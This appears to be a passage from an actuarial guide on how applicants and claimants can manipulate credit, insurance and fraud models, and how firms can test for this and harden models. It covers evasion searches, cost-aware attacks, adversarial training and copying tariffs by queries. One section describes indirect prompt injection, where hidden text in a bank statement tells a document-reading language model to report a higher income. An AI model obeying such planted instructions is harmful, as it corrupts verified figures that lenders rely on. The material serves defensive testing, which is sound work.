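The researchers weighted the search's four aims: obeying the rules (1,000), a large overdraft (100), a low risk score (2) and a small change from the original (1). When they dropped the last aim, the search moved so far from real customers that none of its requests was valid. When they dropped the aim of a large overdraft, 18.8% of starting points gave a valid approval, but none was for a relevant amount. A lender that tests without that aim could therefore count hundreds of successful evasions even though none was worth attempting.

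No customer could have run this attack through the bank's ordinary channels, because the search ran for 10,000 generations of 40 variants, or up to 400,000 trial requests per starting point, and the full run took about 24 days. An insider could run it, as could an outsider with a good copy of the model. The attack also gave the bank new training examples, and after the researchers retrained the forest on them, the same attack found nothing.

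### Fixed fields, categories and arithmetic links

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and sorts the rules that a changed record must obey. Some fields are fixed, such as a date of birth. Others accept only certain values, such as a loan purpose chosen from the list on the form. Some fields depend on others through arithmetic or a business rule. The review treats plausibility separately, since a form can satisfy every rule and still make an underwriter suspicious, for instance if a high income appears beside an unlikely job.

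The arithmetic links need the most care because they can help the attacker. The £59,600 in the scorecard example is correct only if the ratio stays at 30%. If the lender's software computes the ratio itself, from the stated income and £9,000 of debts on the bureau file, then stating a higher income also lowers the ratio. The applicant needs an income I (in £000) for which −1.7 − 0.02 × I + 27/I is no more than −1.99. The lowest such income is about £44,800, which gives a ratio of 20.1%. Holding the ratio at 30% would therefore overstate the income the applicant has to claim by almost £15,000.

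Software can handle such links by turning each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the breach. Suppose a loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. A record with a 48-month term, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 12 for the first breach and 2 for the second. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) used this idea to build two attacks. One follows the gradient of the model's error minus the penalty, and the other is a genetic search.

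*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) improved the gradient attack and combined it with the genetic search. The new gradient attack shortens its steps when progress stalls, starts from a random point as well as the original one, and after each step recalculates any field that a formula determines. The genetic search then runs only on the cases where the gradient attack failed, which saves time.

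The test used 1.2 million Lending Club loans, a fifth of which had gone bad. It held 19 fields fixed and imposed ten relations between fields. The table shows the percentage of bad loans that each of five neural networks still recognised as bad after the attack.

| Network | No attack | 2021 gradient attack | New gradient attack | Genetic search | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
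| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The 2021 gradient attack reveals no weakness in any of these five networks, but four of them fail badly under the combined attack. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, so a validation report should name the attack and its settings.

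Even the combined attack misses some changes that would fool a model. When the researchers allowed larger changes, the share of bad loans that STG recognised under attack rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. The larger limit permits every change the smaller one did, so the network cannot have become safer. Instead, the attack found fewer successful changes because it had more possibilities to search.

Writing the rules by hand takes time, so in *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) tried to extract them from the data automatically. Their system looks for combinations of values that almost never occur together and forbids them. It then attacks a neural network, limiting the size of each change and the number of fields changed, and uses a solver to repair any record that breaks a rule. Successful attacks altered 15% to 30% of the fields on average, or roughly two to four of the 10 to 13 fields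 in each dataset. The three datasets covered phishing websites, a bank's marketing campaign and personal income, and none covered credit scoring.

On the marketing data, 88.3% of genuine customers obeyed all 5,000 extracted rules, so about one real customer in eight broke at least one and would have been classed as impossible. The rules caught 75.1% of the records that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. In a small trial, the researchers also tried to rebuild 11 real phishing pages according to the attack's instructions, and up to about 55% of the altered pages worked and escaped detection. Using the extracted rules was no more effective there than changing as few fields as possible.

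Insurers and lenders can reasonably use extracted rules as a first draft for an underwriter to correct. The underwriter will know, for example, that a student can be 40 and married, and that a 25-year-old cannot have held a full licence for 20 years.

### Putting a price on each change

Most of these studies measure an attack by how far the altered record is from the honest one, rather than by what the changes cost the applicant. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) assigns a cost to every change and defines the attacker's profit as the gain from a successful attack minus the total cost. The cost of changing a value can depend on the direction of the change. For example, an applicant might need a forged payslip to claim a higher income but nothing to claim a lower one.

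Their search changes the form one field at a time. At each step, it picks the change that improves the score most per pound it costs. It uses only the score, so it works on boosted trees as well as regressions. Keeping the ten or a hundred best versions of the form at each step, instead of only the best one, did not raise the success rate of this greedy search.

In an experiment on about 600,000 card payments, the attacker could change the card type, email domain and device. The attack's average success rate against a logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network was 45% with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with unlimited money. In a second experiment, on Twitter accounts run by automated programs, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with a budget of 1,000 per account, but only 22% of the time when the gain from each attack had to at least cover its cost.

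The same calculation applies to the scorecard. Suppose the loan is worth £400 to the applicant. Misstating its purpose takes effort worth £5, which leaves a profit of £395, while a forged payslip costs £250 and leaves £150. If the lender starts asking for a builder's invoice, and a forged one costs £300, the payslip becomes the cheaper route. The tester should therefore rerun the search after every proposed change to the form. Adding a 10% chance of a £2,000 penalty to the payslip raises its expected cost to £450, which is more than the loan is worth, so a rational applicant would not forge one.

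These tests depend on which fields are treated as mutable, and researchers choose very differently. Ghamizi and colleagues allowed 16 of 46 inputs to change. Kireev and colleagues allowed 28 of 33 for a dataset of home-loan applicants. Neither choice is wrong, but an attack's success rate means little without the list of mutable fields. The actuary should agree the list with underwriters and fraud investigators before anyone runs an attack, because it is tempting to shorten it after seeing the results.

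### An attack on claims fraud detection

Fraud models are also open to manipulation, in this case by claimants who want a false claim to pass. The attack in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, 2025) succeeded 99% of the time against both a neural network and a boosted tree model.

The attack used a generator, a network that turns random numbers into artificial claims. A surrogate model classified the claims, and training adjusted the generator until its claims passed as honest. The attacker needs to see the target model's output but not its internals or its training data.

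The experiment was much smaller than its headline suggests. The researchers used 1,000 records with 38 fields each, and held back a fifth of the records for testing. Despite the paper's title, the data appear to come from motor insurance, since the influential fields included the vehicle claim, the severity of the incident and the policyholder's hobbies. The neural network also detected fraud poorly even before any attack, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed frauds and false alarms) of 0.42.

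The more serious problem is that the generator starts from random numbers, not from a fraud that somebody wants to commit. Pang and Li describe no check that the resulting claims are possible. In the Luxembourg study, such a check reduced success rates of up to 80% to zero. Pang and Li's comparison with random noise raises the same doubt, because large random changes were enough to cut the boosted model's accuracy from 81% to 7% when the inputs could take any value.

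A more informative test would start with confirmed frauds from the insurer's own files. The tester would leave unchanged the facts the insurer can verify, such as the policy dates and the garage's invoice, and measure how many of these claims could pass if the claimant described the rest differently. A fraud model passes most claims by design, so the tester should first establish a baseline by measuring how many of the same frauds pass unaltered.

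### Measuring how many applicants misstate

Laboratory success rates show what applicants could do, but to estimate a loss, the actuary also needs to know how many actually do it. Market-wide figures are a weak guide. Pang and Li repeat an estimate that fraud consumes 3% to 10% of American medical insurance funds, or $21 billion to $71 billion, but that range is too wide for pricing and concerns claims rather than applications. Counts of detected fraud are too low because they leave out lies that nobody caught.

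A firm can measure its own misstatement rate by checking a random sample of loans. Suppose the imaginary group that makes 100,000 personal loans a year picks 400 accepted loans at random, asks what the borrowers spent the money on, and finds that 12 had misstated the purpose. The estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 5.2%. If each lie hid as much expected loss as the one in the scorecard example, the group would be underestimating its expected loss by about £1.8 million a year, with an interval of £1.0 million to £3.1 million. If investigators instead picked loans they found suspicious, the result would show how often their suspicions were right, not how common misstatement is across all accepted loans.

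Insurers can gather evidence more cheaply from their quote logs, by counting how many people change an answer between quotes and how many of them then buy at the lower price. Any one customer may have been correcting a mistake. But if customers switch from street parking to a garage ten times as often as the other way round, honest mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference.

### Lying, gaming and real improvement

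Applicants also respond honestly to a scoring rule, so a test that counts every changed input as an attack will treat good customers as cheats. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models such responses as a game with two moves. The firm chooses its rule, and each applicant then picks the features that maximise the benefit of the decision minus the cost of changing. Applicants change their features only if acceptance is worth more to them than the cost of reaching the cut-off. The firm should choose a rule that works well after people have responded to it, which may differ from the one that best fits past data.

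In the basic version of the game, changing the features does not affect the applicant's true risk. Later work relaxed that assumption because some changes do affect it. The scorecard contains an example of each kind of change.

| What the refused applicant does | Is the file accurate? | Model's probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the loan is for home repairs | No | 10.0% | 19.8% |
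| Conceals £6,000 of debt | No | 11.9% | 19.8% |
| Repays £6,000 of card debt with money from a relative, who expects it back | Yes, for debts the bureau records | 11.9% | About 19.8% |
| Repays £6,000 of card debt from savings | Yes | 11.9% | 11.9%, if debt causes default |

The last three rows give the model the same input, since each lowers the ratio to 10%. Verification would catch the concealed debt but not the relative's loan, which games the ratio without a false entry. The lender should welcome the repayment from savings.

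The last row includes an "if" because a regression coefficient measures association, and paying off a card lowers the risk only to the extent that debt makes people default. If borrowers with high balances also tend to have unstable jobs, part of the coefficient reflects the jobs, and repaying the card will not remove that part of the risk. Similarly, insurance customers who ask for quotes several weeks before renewal may claim less than those who wait until the last day, perhaps because they are more organised. Once consumer websites recommend asking early, disorganised people do it too, and the variable loses its predictive value even though nobody has lied.

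For each field an applicant can change, the tester should record whether the firm can verify it and whether a real change would alter the risk. Fitting an alarm or repaying a loan can be verified and does alter the risk, so the model isn't weak for responding to either. The tester should concentrate on fields that can change the score without changing the risk. These records also help the firm decide how to explain refusals to applicants. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed the decision, which is what an applicant needs to know to evade the model. It does least harm when applicants can, in practice, change the field it identifies only by becoming a better risk.

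### Models that read photographs and documents

Insurers now use models to estimate repair costs from photographs, and lenders use them to read payslips and bank statements. Early attacks on tabular data failed because they produced impossible records, such as one with a negative income. Images offer less of this protection because almost any arrangement of pixels is valid.

The simplest manipulation is to submit a false picture. A claimant can enlarge a dent with editing software, use an image generator to add a crack to a windscreen, or send a photograph of someone else's car. None of this requires knowledge of the model, because the picture is meant to deceive a human reader as well. A subtler attack changes the pixels enough to alter the model's estimate but too little for a person to notice. Gradient methods were originally used for this kind of attack, and limiting the size of the change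 makes sense again here. This attack takes more skill, and the change has to survive the compression and resizing that most upload pages apply.

To test for false pictures, the insurer can take settled claims with known repair bills, have colleagues edit some of the photographs, and run the edited and unedited photographs through the whole process, including any detector of edited images. The detector's false positive rate matters a great deal. Suppose 400 of 20,000 motor claims a year contain edited photographs, and a detector catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest claims. It flags 280 claims with edited photographs and 196 honest claims, so about two in five flagged claims are honest. A flag should therefore lead to an inspection or a request for more pictures, not a refusal.

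Using a language model to read applicants' documents creates a different problem, because the model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An applicant could add a sentence to a bank statement, in white letters on a white page or in type too small to notice, telling the model to report a higher income or describe the file as complete. A human reviewer would see an ordinary statement. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the instruction in material that someone else will give the model, instead of addressing the model directly.

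The false figure then enters the scorecard as though the lender had verified it. In the worked example, a stated income of £44,800 was hard to use because a payslip would contradict it. If the applicant can instruct the model that reads the payslip to report that figure, the payslip check no longer works.

A tester can check whether a model follows hidden instructions without designing a harmful document. They can add a harmless hidden instruction to a copy of a genuine statement, such as one asking the model to include a particular word in its summary, and see whether the word appears. The tester should try several hiding places, such as the margins, the file's properties and text inside an image, and compare the extracted figures with those from the clean copy. The test has to cover everything the model can do. A hidden instruction can corrupt a score even if the model only copies numbers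 into fields, and if the model can also approve payments or send emails, the instruction could trigger those too.

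## Making a model harder to manipulate

When applicants can profit from a false answer, a firm can change how it collects the answer or how the model uses it. It should look at collection first, because checking answers can remove false ones, whereas changing the model only reduces how much applicants gain from them.

### Checking the answer

Verifying applicants' information makes lying more expensive. It doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and later versions may improve because they train on true values. Verification fails if a convincing forgery costs less than the applicant stands to gain, or if an instruction hidden in the evidence causes the software reading it to return a wrong result.

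In the scorecard example, a borrower who wanted money for a business but claimed it was for home repairs hid £588 of expected loss. If a check costs £15 and catches every lie, it breaks even when about 2.6% (15/588) of the people checked are lying.

That figure is optimistic. Some forgeries get through, some honest applicants give up when asked for an invoice, and a lender that refuses a liar also gives up the margin it had built into the loan. Let q be the share of checked applicants who are lying, d the share of lies the check catches, L the hidden loss, m the margin per loan, k the cost of a check and a the share of honest applicants who give up. The check pays if

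q × d × (L − m) > k + (1 − q) × a × m.

With d at 80%, m at £200 and a at 5%, the break-even rate rises from 2.6% to 7.8%. Few lenders will find that 8% of their borrowers lie about one field, so most need to choose whom to check.

A lender can ask for evidence only when a false answer could have changed its decision. After accepting an application, the lender's software scores it again with the unverified field set to its least favourable value, and the lender asks for evidence if the new score would lead to a refusal. On the scorecard, a business purpose adds 0.8 to the log-odds and the lender refuses at 12%. It therefore needs evidence only from applicants who state another purpose and score between 5.8% and 12%, since below 5.8% it would accept a business loan too.

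The imaginary group has 100,000 loans a year, 3% of them obtained with a false purpose. Suppose a quarter of the loans fall in the band where the stated purpose can change the decision, and that this quarter contains 80% of the lies, because those applicants had the most reason to lie.

| Whom the lender checks | Checks | Lies among them | Net gain if checks are perfect and margins are ignored | Net gain on the fuller formula |
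|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every borrower | 100,000 | 3,000 (3.0%) | £264,000 | −£1,539,000 |
| Those whose decision would flip | 25,000 | 2,400 (9.6%) | £1,036,000 | £144,000 |

The table overstates the benefit of the blanket check because it counts £588 for every lie, including lies that didn't change the decision. A lender that sets interest rates by risk does lose money on those lies. An applicant just below the band who lies hides about £374, so that lender should trigger the check on a change in price instead.

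If the rule is applied to income, setting an unverified figure to zero would change the decision for almost every applicant. A plausible low value works better, such as one from the bottom tenth of incomes for the stated occupation. Applicants may also learn which answers trigger a check, so the lender should check a small random sample of applications outside the band. This also keeps its estimate of the misstatement rate up to date.

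### Using someone else's record

Lenders and insurers can keep applicants from misstating some facts on an application by getting those facts from another source. A lender can use a credit bureau, a payroll company or the applicant's bank, and an insurer can look up a vehicle instead of asking about it.

Replacing only part of an input with more reliable data may achieve little. According to the field list in Jovian's *Keras API Project Exercise*, Lending Club divided a borrower's monthly debt payments by self-reported income, which it verified in only some cases. Even if the debt figure was reliable, a borrower could lower the ratio by overstating their income.

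Outside records are also incomplete. Niewzwaag and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve figure that roughly 11% of American adults have no credit file or too little in it to score. The lender has to rely on what these applicants enter on the form or refuse them, and a model that treats a missing record as a bad sign penalises recent immigrants and the young. Records can also be out of date, and an impostor can benefit from the good record of the person they impersonate. An insurer that shows the retrieved data to the visitor also risks leaking it, as the American quote tools did.

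### Limiting a field's weight

If a firm can neither verify a field nor replace it, it can reduce the field's effect on the premium. Suppose drivers who park on the street cost £115 a year in claims and those with a garage cost £100, and that a fifth of the drivers who declare a garage really park on the street. Drivers who declare a garage then cost £103 on average, and a tariff fitted to those claims gives street parking a relativity of about 1.12 instead of 1.15. Refitting alone cuts the saving from lying from 13.0% to 10.4%, but honest garage owners pay 3% too much.

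The insurer could go further and cap the relativity at 1.05. If the two declared groups are the same size, it has to charge about £106.30 to drivers who declare a garage and £111.70 to the rest to collect the same total. Lying then saves only 4.8%, but honest garage owners pay 6.3% too much, and a competitor that verifies parking can undercut the insurer for those customers. A cap therefore makes most sense for fields that predict little.

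Capping the coefficient of an unverified field can fail if the modeller refits the other coefficients freely. Correlated fields may absorb the effect, and some of those may be just as easy to misstate. The modeller should therefore monitor the largest change in score that an applicant can get from all the unverified fields together. This is also the only practical measure for boosted trees, which have no single coefficient to cap.

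### Constraining the model's shape

A monotonic constraint makes the estimated risk move in only one direction as an input rises. For example, a higher income can lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. In a boosted tree model, the fitting software rejects any split that breaks the rule and restricts the values that later splits in the same tree can assign.

Without the constraint, a model can reward applicants for understating a strength, such as their years in employment. In the Lending Club data of Niewzwaag and colleagues, 20% of borrowers with nine years in employment failed to repay, compared with 18.9% of those with six. A scorecard with a separate coefficient for each year would therefore give someone with nine years in employment a reason to claim six.

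Monotonicity also makes testing easier. If the estimate can only fall as each mutable field improves, an applicant gets the lowest estimate by setting every such field to its most favourable believable value. The tester can find the exact worst case by scoring that one form, without a search that might miss it. For unordered fields such as loan purpose, the tester still has to try each option.

The constraint reduces accuracy only slightly if the real relationship runs in one direction, and the actuary can measure the loss by fitting the model with and without the constraint. Choosing the direction takes judgement. A notebook by Hall (2019) trains a constrained boosted tree model on credit card defaults and sets the direction for each input from its simple correlation with default. This method can produce odd rules. In the *Keras API Project*, a completed version of the Jovian exercise, the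 number of mortgages has a correlation of 0.07 with repayment, so a model of those loans built by Hall's method could never raise its estimate of default risk because an applicant took out another mortgage.

No shape constraint stops an applicant from overstating income. The constraint removes the perverse lies and leaves the obvious ones.

### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training includes manipulated applications in the training data. Ordinary fitting chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on honest forms. Adversarial training solves

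min over θ of E[max ℓ(f_θ(x′), y)],

where the maximum runs over every form x′ that the applicant could submit. The inner problem is the attacker's and the outer one is the firm's. Because the best attack depends on θ, the software attacks the current model, updates it on the results, and then has to attack again.

The one-step attack described earlier lowered the log-odds on the small logistic regression scorecard by 0.78, which is the step of 0.1 multiplied by the sum of the absolute scaled coefficients, 4 + 3 + 0.8. Adversarial training can reduce that figure only by shrinking those coefficients, so for a scorecard it is largely an automatic way of limiting the weight of mutable fields, with the same drawbacks.

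Adversarial training usually generates its attacks with gradient methods, which don't work on trees. Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei, in *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, extended adversarial training to boosted ensembles, and Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, applied it to card fraud. They used about 34 million payments made without the physical card, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Their attacks changed only what a fraudster controls, such as the amount, time or card, and then updated the inputs that depend on those. For example, cutting a payment from 100 to 50 also cuts the card's spending over the past hour from 1,200 to 1,150. They replaced 5% of the frauds in the training data with attacked versions, updated the model and repeated these steps.

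The hardened models performed 4% to 7% worse on unaltered payments, measured by the area under the ROC curve at false positive rates up to 1%, but hardening prevented a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary model did no better than guessing. If a firm loses 4% to 7% of performance when it isn't under attack and avoids a 30% loss when it is, hardening improves average performance once the firm is under attack more than roughly 12% to 19% of the time. A card network is probably attacked that often, but a lender would first need to measure how many of its applicants misstate anything.

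### The University of Twente study

Niewzwaag and colleagues at the University of Twente, whose gradient attacks on undefended models are described in the previous section, ran the most detailed test of defences on loan data. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer on clean Lending Club data, on four versions in which a single attack had altered a fifth of the records, and on a version that mixed the attacks. They then tested every model on clean and attacked data.

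Besides the three gradient attacks, the experiments included random corruption, which pushes some numbers to their extremes and swaps some categories. The attacks could change fields such as loan purpose and postcode. Without a defence, the models' AUC fell from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88. The table gives the AUC for the transformer.

| Training data | Clean test | One-step gradient attack | DeepFool | Random corruption |
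|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| One-step gradient attack | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Random corruption | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training against one gradient attack helped against the others but not against random corruption, and training on random corruption did not help against gradient attacks. The researchers recommend mixed training for lenders that do not know which to expect. They also advise plausibility checks and external verification, particularly for influential inputs.

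### Why attacked data scored higher than clean data

An actuary should be suspicious of the 0.98 figures. An applicant can always submit the honest form, so a competent attack never leaves the attacker worse off. Melo and colleagues say that in their own test, a model's performance under attack can at best equal its performance on clean data. In the Twente study, the transformer trained on the one-step attack caught 68% of defaulters who filled in the form honestly and 94% of those who used the attack, so a sensible defaulter would not use it.

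The researchers attribute this result to the gradient attacks shifting the mutable fields by a fixed amount, which the trained model learns to recognise. The share of good borrowers that each model accepted was identical on clean data and under every gradient attack, so the attacks appear to have altered only the defaulters' records. If so, a model can score well by treating the shift as a sign of default. In live business, good borrowers exaggerate too, so the shift would be a much weaker sign of default.

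Second, the logistic regression shows the same rise, from 0.898 on clean data to 0.947 under attack. A gradient attack aimed at a logistic regression can only lower a defaulter's estimated risk, which can't improve the ranking. The attack that altered the test records must therefore have targeted a different model, most likely the undefended one. A real attacker would adapt to the new model, so the 0.98 measures how well the model detects an old attack. The smaller gains from DeepFool training, which the researchers regard as real hardening, are more believable. DeepFool had cut the share of defaulters caught by the regression from 76% to 56%, and training restored it to 77%. That recovery still needs to be confirmed with an attack aimed at the trained model.

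### Does the postcode give away the outcome?

A second problem is that the data may leak the outcome. According to serval-uni-lu's documentation page *Datasets*, many prepared versions of the Lending Club data do this, "making the prediction trivial". The Twente models reached an AUC of 0.90. K-Dense's *LendingClub OOT Default Prediction Report* (2026), a software vendor's worked example, used only information available when Lending Club made each loan, and reached 0.708 on loans from a later year.

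The Twente file looks like the one in the *Keras API Project*. Both have 396,030 rows, the same fields have the same shares of missing values, and the default rates by length of employment match to within rounding. Jovian describes its file as a "special version" with extra material for students. It has full street addresses, although Lending Club's field contained only the first three digits of the postcode. The addresses look invented, since postcode 05113 appears in both South Dakota and West Virginia, and the notebook's list of inputs allows only ten postcodes for the whole country.

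With those postcodes among its inputs, the notebook's small neural network flagged 7,048 loans as defaults and was right about 6,830 of them, or 97%, but it missed 56% of the defaulters. This pattern would arise if certain postcodes in the file contained only defaulters, and ordinary credit data don't produce it. *lendingclub-loan* (liamarguedas, 2023), a project on what appears to be the same file, found that the most valuable inputs came from the address. Counting defaults by postcode would quickly show whether this explanation is right, and anyone who uses this dataset should do that first.

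The postcode probably also distorts the robustness results. Random corruption swaps postcodes, and if a postcode reveals the loan's outcome, no training can recover that information after a swap. The researchers repeated the study on loans from Prosper, another American online lender, using the borrower's state instead of the postcode. Clean AUCs were only 0.70 to 0.71, and random corruption lowered them by less than 0.01, against about 0.04 on Lending Club. Because this left almost no damage for a defence to repair, the Prosper results are weak evidence on whether protection transfers to random corruption. Gradient attacks did far more harm on Prosper, cutting the neural network's AUC from 0.698 to 0.588 and, with DeepFool, to 0.545. A lender's own undefended model will probably behave more like the Prosper models than the Lending Club ones. Training again produced implausible gains, with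 the neural network's AUC reaching 0.81 to 0.83 on attacked data.

Adversarial training may still be worth trying, provided the tester runs new attacks against each trained model. *TabularBench*, a public benchmark for neural networks on tabular data, includes seven defences and tests them with the combined gradient and search attack described in the previous section.

### Watching for repeated applications

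Applicants who look for the right answer by trial and error submit several similar applications. The firm can link applications that share a person, vehicle, address or device within, say, 30 days, and flag any series in which the score improves after a change to an unverified field and little else. This doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

Many honest people produce the same pattern when they correct a mistake or ask what a different loan would cost. Suppose 3% of 100,000 applicants lie, 40% of the liars try more than one version, and 4% of honest applicants change one field. The rule flags 1,200 liars and 3,880 honest people. Refusing everyone flagged would turn away about three honest applicants for every liar. But 24% of those flagged are lying, well above the 7.8% at which a check breaks even, so the flag is a good reason to ask for evidence.

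Monitoring misses anyone who needs only one attempt, such as an applicant who has already learned from a broker or online forum which answer works. It also misses attempts spread over several lenders or made under invented names. Limiting the number of requests makes trial and error harder and slows copying of the model, but it does not stop these cases either.

### What honest applicants pay

In the targeted checking example, the lender catches 1,920 liars a year and drives away 1,130 honest borrowers. The honest borrowers who leave are unlikely to be a random group. A salaried employee can upload a payslip in a minute, while someone who is self-employed or has several part-time jobs may need days to gather equivalent proof. The lender should record who abandons an application at the check and accept more than one kind of evidence.

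Adversarial training can unintentionally change how many good borrowers a model rejects and how many defaulters it catches. After DeepFool training, the Twente neural network wrongly classed 19.0% of good Lending Club borrowers as defaulters, up from 17.5%, or about 750 more people in a test set of about 62,600. The transformer trained on the one-step attack rejected fewer good borrowers, but it caught only 68% of the defaulters who had filled in their forms honestly, down from 76%. Much of this change is equivalent to moving the cut-off, so a lender should reset the cut-off after retraining, before comparing the retrained model with the original.

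### When a plain scorecard is the better choice

A scorecard built on verified fields is preferable when a complex model is only slightly more accurate, or when its extra accuracy comes mainly from answers that nobody checks. The actuary can test for this by fitting both models to the verified fields alone, then refitting them with the unverified fields included.

In the Twente study, the transformer's extra complexity improved performance very little. On clean Lending Club data, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.904 and the transformer 0.905. On clean Prosper data, the regression had 0.702 and the transformer 0.711, but under the one-step attack the undefended regression did better, with 0.666 against the transformer's 0.643. Under DeepFool the two were about level. Another advantage of the regression is that an actuary can calculate by hand how much any false input would change the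 score. Card fraud is a stronger case for boosted trees, because the model of Melo and colleagues uses about 250 inputs, many of them summaries of past payments that a fraudster can influence but not enter directly.

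## Measuring how easily a model or tariff can be copied

To copy a model, an outsider sends it chosen inputs, records the outputs and fits a surrogate to them. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate's output is the same as the original's. For prices, which rarely match to the penny, the percentage error is more useful. The actuary needs to know how many outputs an outsider must collect to reach a given fidelity. For the simplest models, the actuary can calculate this number with algebra alone.

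### Solving for a scorecard

A logistic regression with d inputs has d coefficients and an intercept. If the lender displays the estimated probability p, each answer becomes a linear equation once the copier converts it to log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d.

The copier chose the x values and knows p, so only the d + 1 coefficients are unknown. Each query gives one equation, so the copier needs d + 1 queries to find them, provided that no equation follows from the others. The small scorecard used to test for misstatement has three inputs, so it can be copied with four queries.

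| Income | Debt ratio | Purpose | Probability shown | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 30% | Home repairs | 9.975% | −2.2 |
| £40,000 | 30% | Home repairs | 8.317% | −2.4 |
| £30,000 | 40% | Home repairs | 13.011% | −1.9 |
| £30,000 | 30% | Business | 19.782% | −1.4 |

Subtracting the first row from each of the others gives the lender's coefficients, which are −0.2 per £10,000 of income, 0.3 per ten points of debt ratio and 0.8 for a business purpose. The intercept of −2.5 can then be calculated from any row.

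In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied a series of logistic regressions this way. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the originals on every case tested. The number of queries needed does not depend on how much data the model was trained on. They also copied a decision tree fitted to German credit data and hosted on the commercial service BigML, with 1,150 queries in less than eleven minutes. The service returned a confidence score with each answer, which was precise enough to identify the branch of the tree that had produced it. The researchers ran these attacks on live services, but the target models were ones they had trained in their own accounts.

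Lenders seldom show applicants a default probability, although a personalised interest rate can come close to one. A bare decision to accept or refuse reveals less, but a copier can still search for the income at which the decision changes. Halving the range from £0 to £200,000 eleven times finds it to within £100. On the scorecard, with a cut-off of 12%, a business borrower with a ratio of 30% needs an income of about £59,600 to be accepted. The threshold is £74,600 for a business borrower with a ratio of 40%, and £19,600 for home repairs at 30%. Ten extra points of ratio therefore raise the income needed by £15,000, and borrowing for business rather than home repairs raises it by £40,000. Finding the three thresholds takes 33 queries instead of four, and they reproduce every decision the scorecard makes, though not the probabilities. On more complex models, Tramèr and colleagues needed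 up to 100 times as many queries when they saw only decisions, but their copies still agreed with the targets on more than 99% of possible inputs.

### Ten quotes for sixty prices

Taking logs turns a multiplicative tariff into the same kind of equation. Suppose a motor tariff has three age bands, four areas and five vehicle groups. It contains 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 prices but only ten parameters: the base premium, two relativities for age, three for area and four for vehicle. A copier can recover all ten parameters from ten exact quotes by asking for the base profile first, then changing one answer at a time.

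| Answer changed | Quotes | Relativities |
|---|---|---|
| None (aged 30 to 59, area 1, group 1) | £400 | 1.00 |
| Age: under 30; 60 or over | £640; £420 | 1.60; 1.05 |
| Area: 2; 3; 4 | £440; £460; £500 | 1.10; 1.15; 1.25 |
| Vehicle group: 2; 3; 4; 5 | £420; £460; £500; £560 | 1.05; 1.15; 1.25; 1.40 |

The copier can now price the other 50 profiles without requesting more quotes. A driver under 30 in area 4 with a group 5 car should pay £400 × 1.60 × 1.25 × 1.40 = £1,120. The copier can check this with one extra quote. If the insurer quotes £1,344 instead, the tariff contains an interaction, perhaps because young drivers in powerful cars pay more than the two relativities imply. A full interaction between age and vehicle adds 2 × 4 = 8 parameters, so the copier would need 18 exact quotes in total.

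A flat fee also breaks the pattern, but someone copying the tariff can work out the fee from four quotes. If £50 of the £400 is a policy fee that the relativities don't multiply, the young driver pays £50 + £350 × 1.60 = £610, the base driver in area 4 pays £487.50, and the young driver in area 4 pays £750, where a purely multiplicative tariff would have given £743.44. Subtracting the fee F from each quote restores the pattern, so (610 − F)(487.5 − F) = (400 − F)(750 − F), and the only solution is F = £50.

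Real tariffs are much larger. British motor tariffs have 40 to 60 rating factors, according to the insurance pricing blog Burning Cost. A tariff with 40 factors of ten levels each would have 10⁴⁰ prices and 361 parameters. Areas and vehicles have far more than ten levels, so they usually account for most of the quotes a copier needs. Every interaction between factors increases the number of quotes needed.

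### What noise does to the count

An insurer might add a small random error to each quote to make its tariff harder to copy, but a copier can reduce the effect of these errors by averaging. Suppose the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 5%. The copier requests n pairs of quotes that differ in one answer and averages the log of their ratio. Each log ratio has a variance of 2 × 0.05², so the standard error of the relativity is 0.05 × √(2/n), which is 1% when n is 50.

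Fifty pairs for each of the nine relativities would take 900 quotes, but the copier can use the same quotes to estimate every factor. If the copier spreads them evenly over all 60 profiles, about 250 quotes are enough to reduce the standard error for vehicle group, the factor with the most levels, to 1%. The standard errors for age and area are then even smaller. The noise raises the number of quotes needed from 10 to about 250, which a script can still collect easily.

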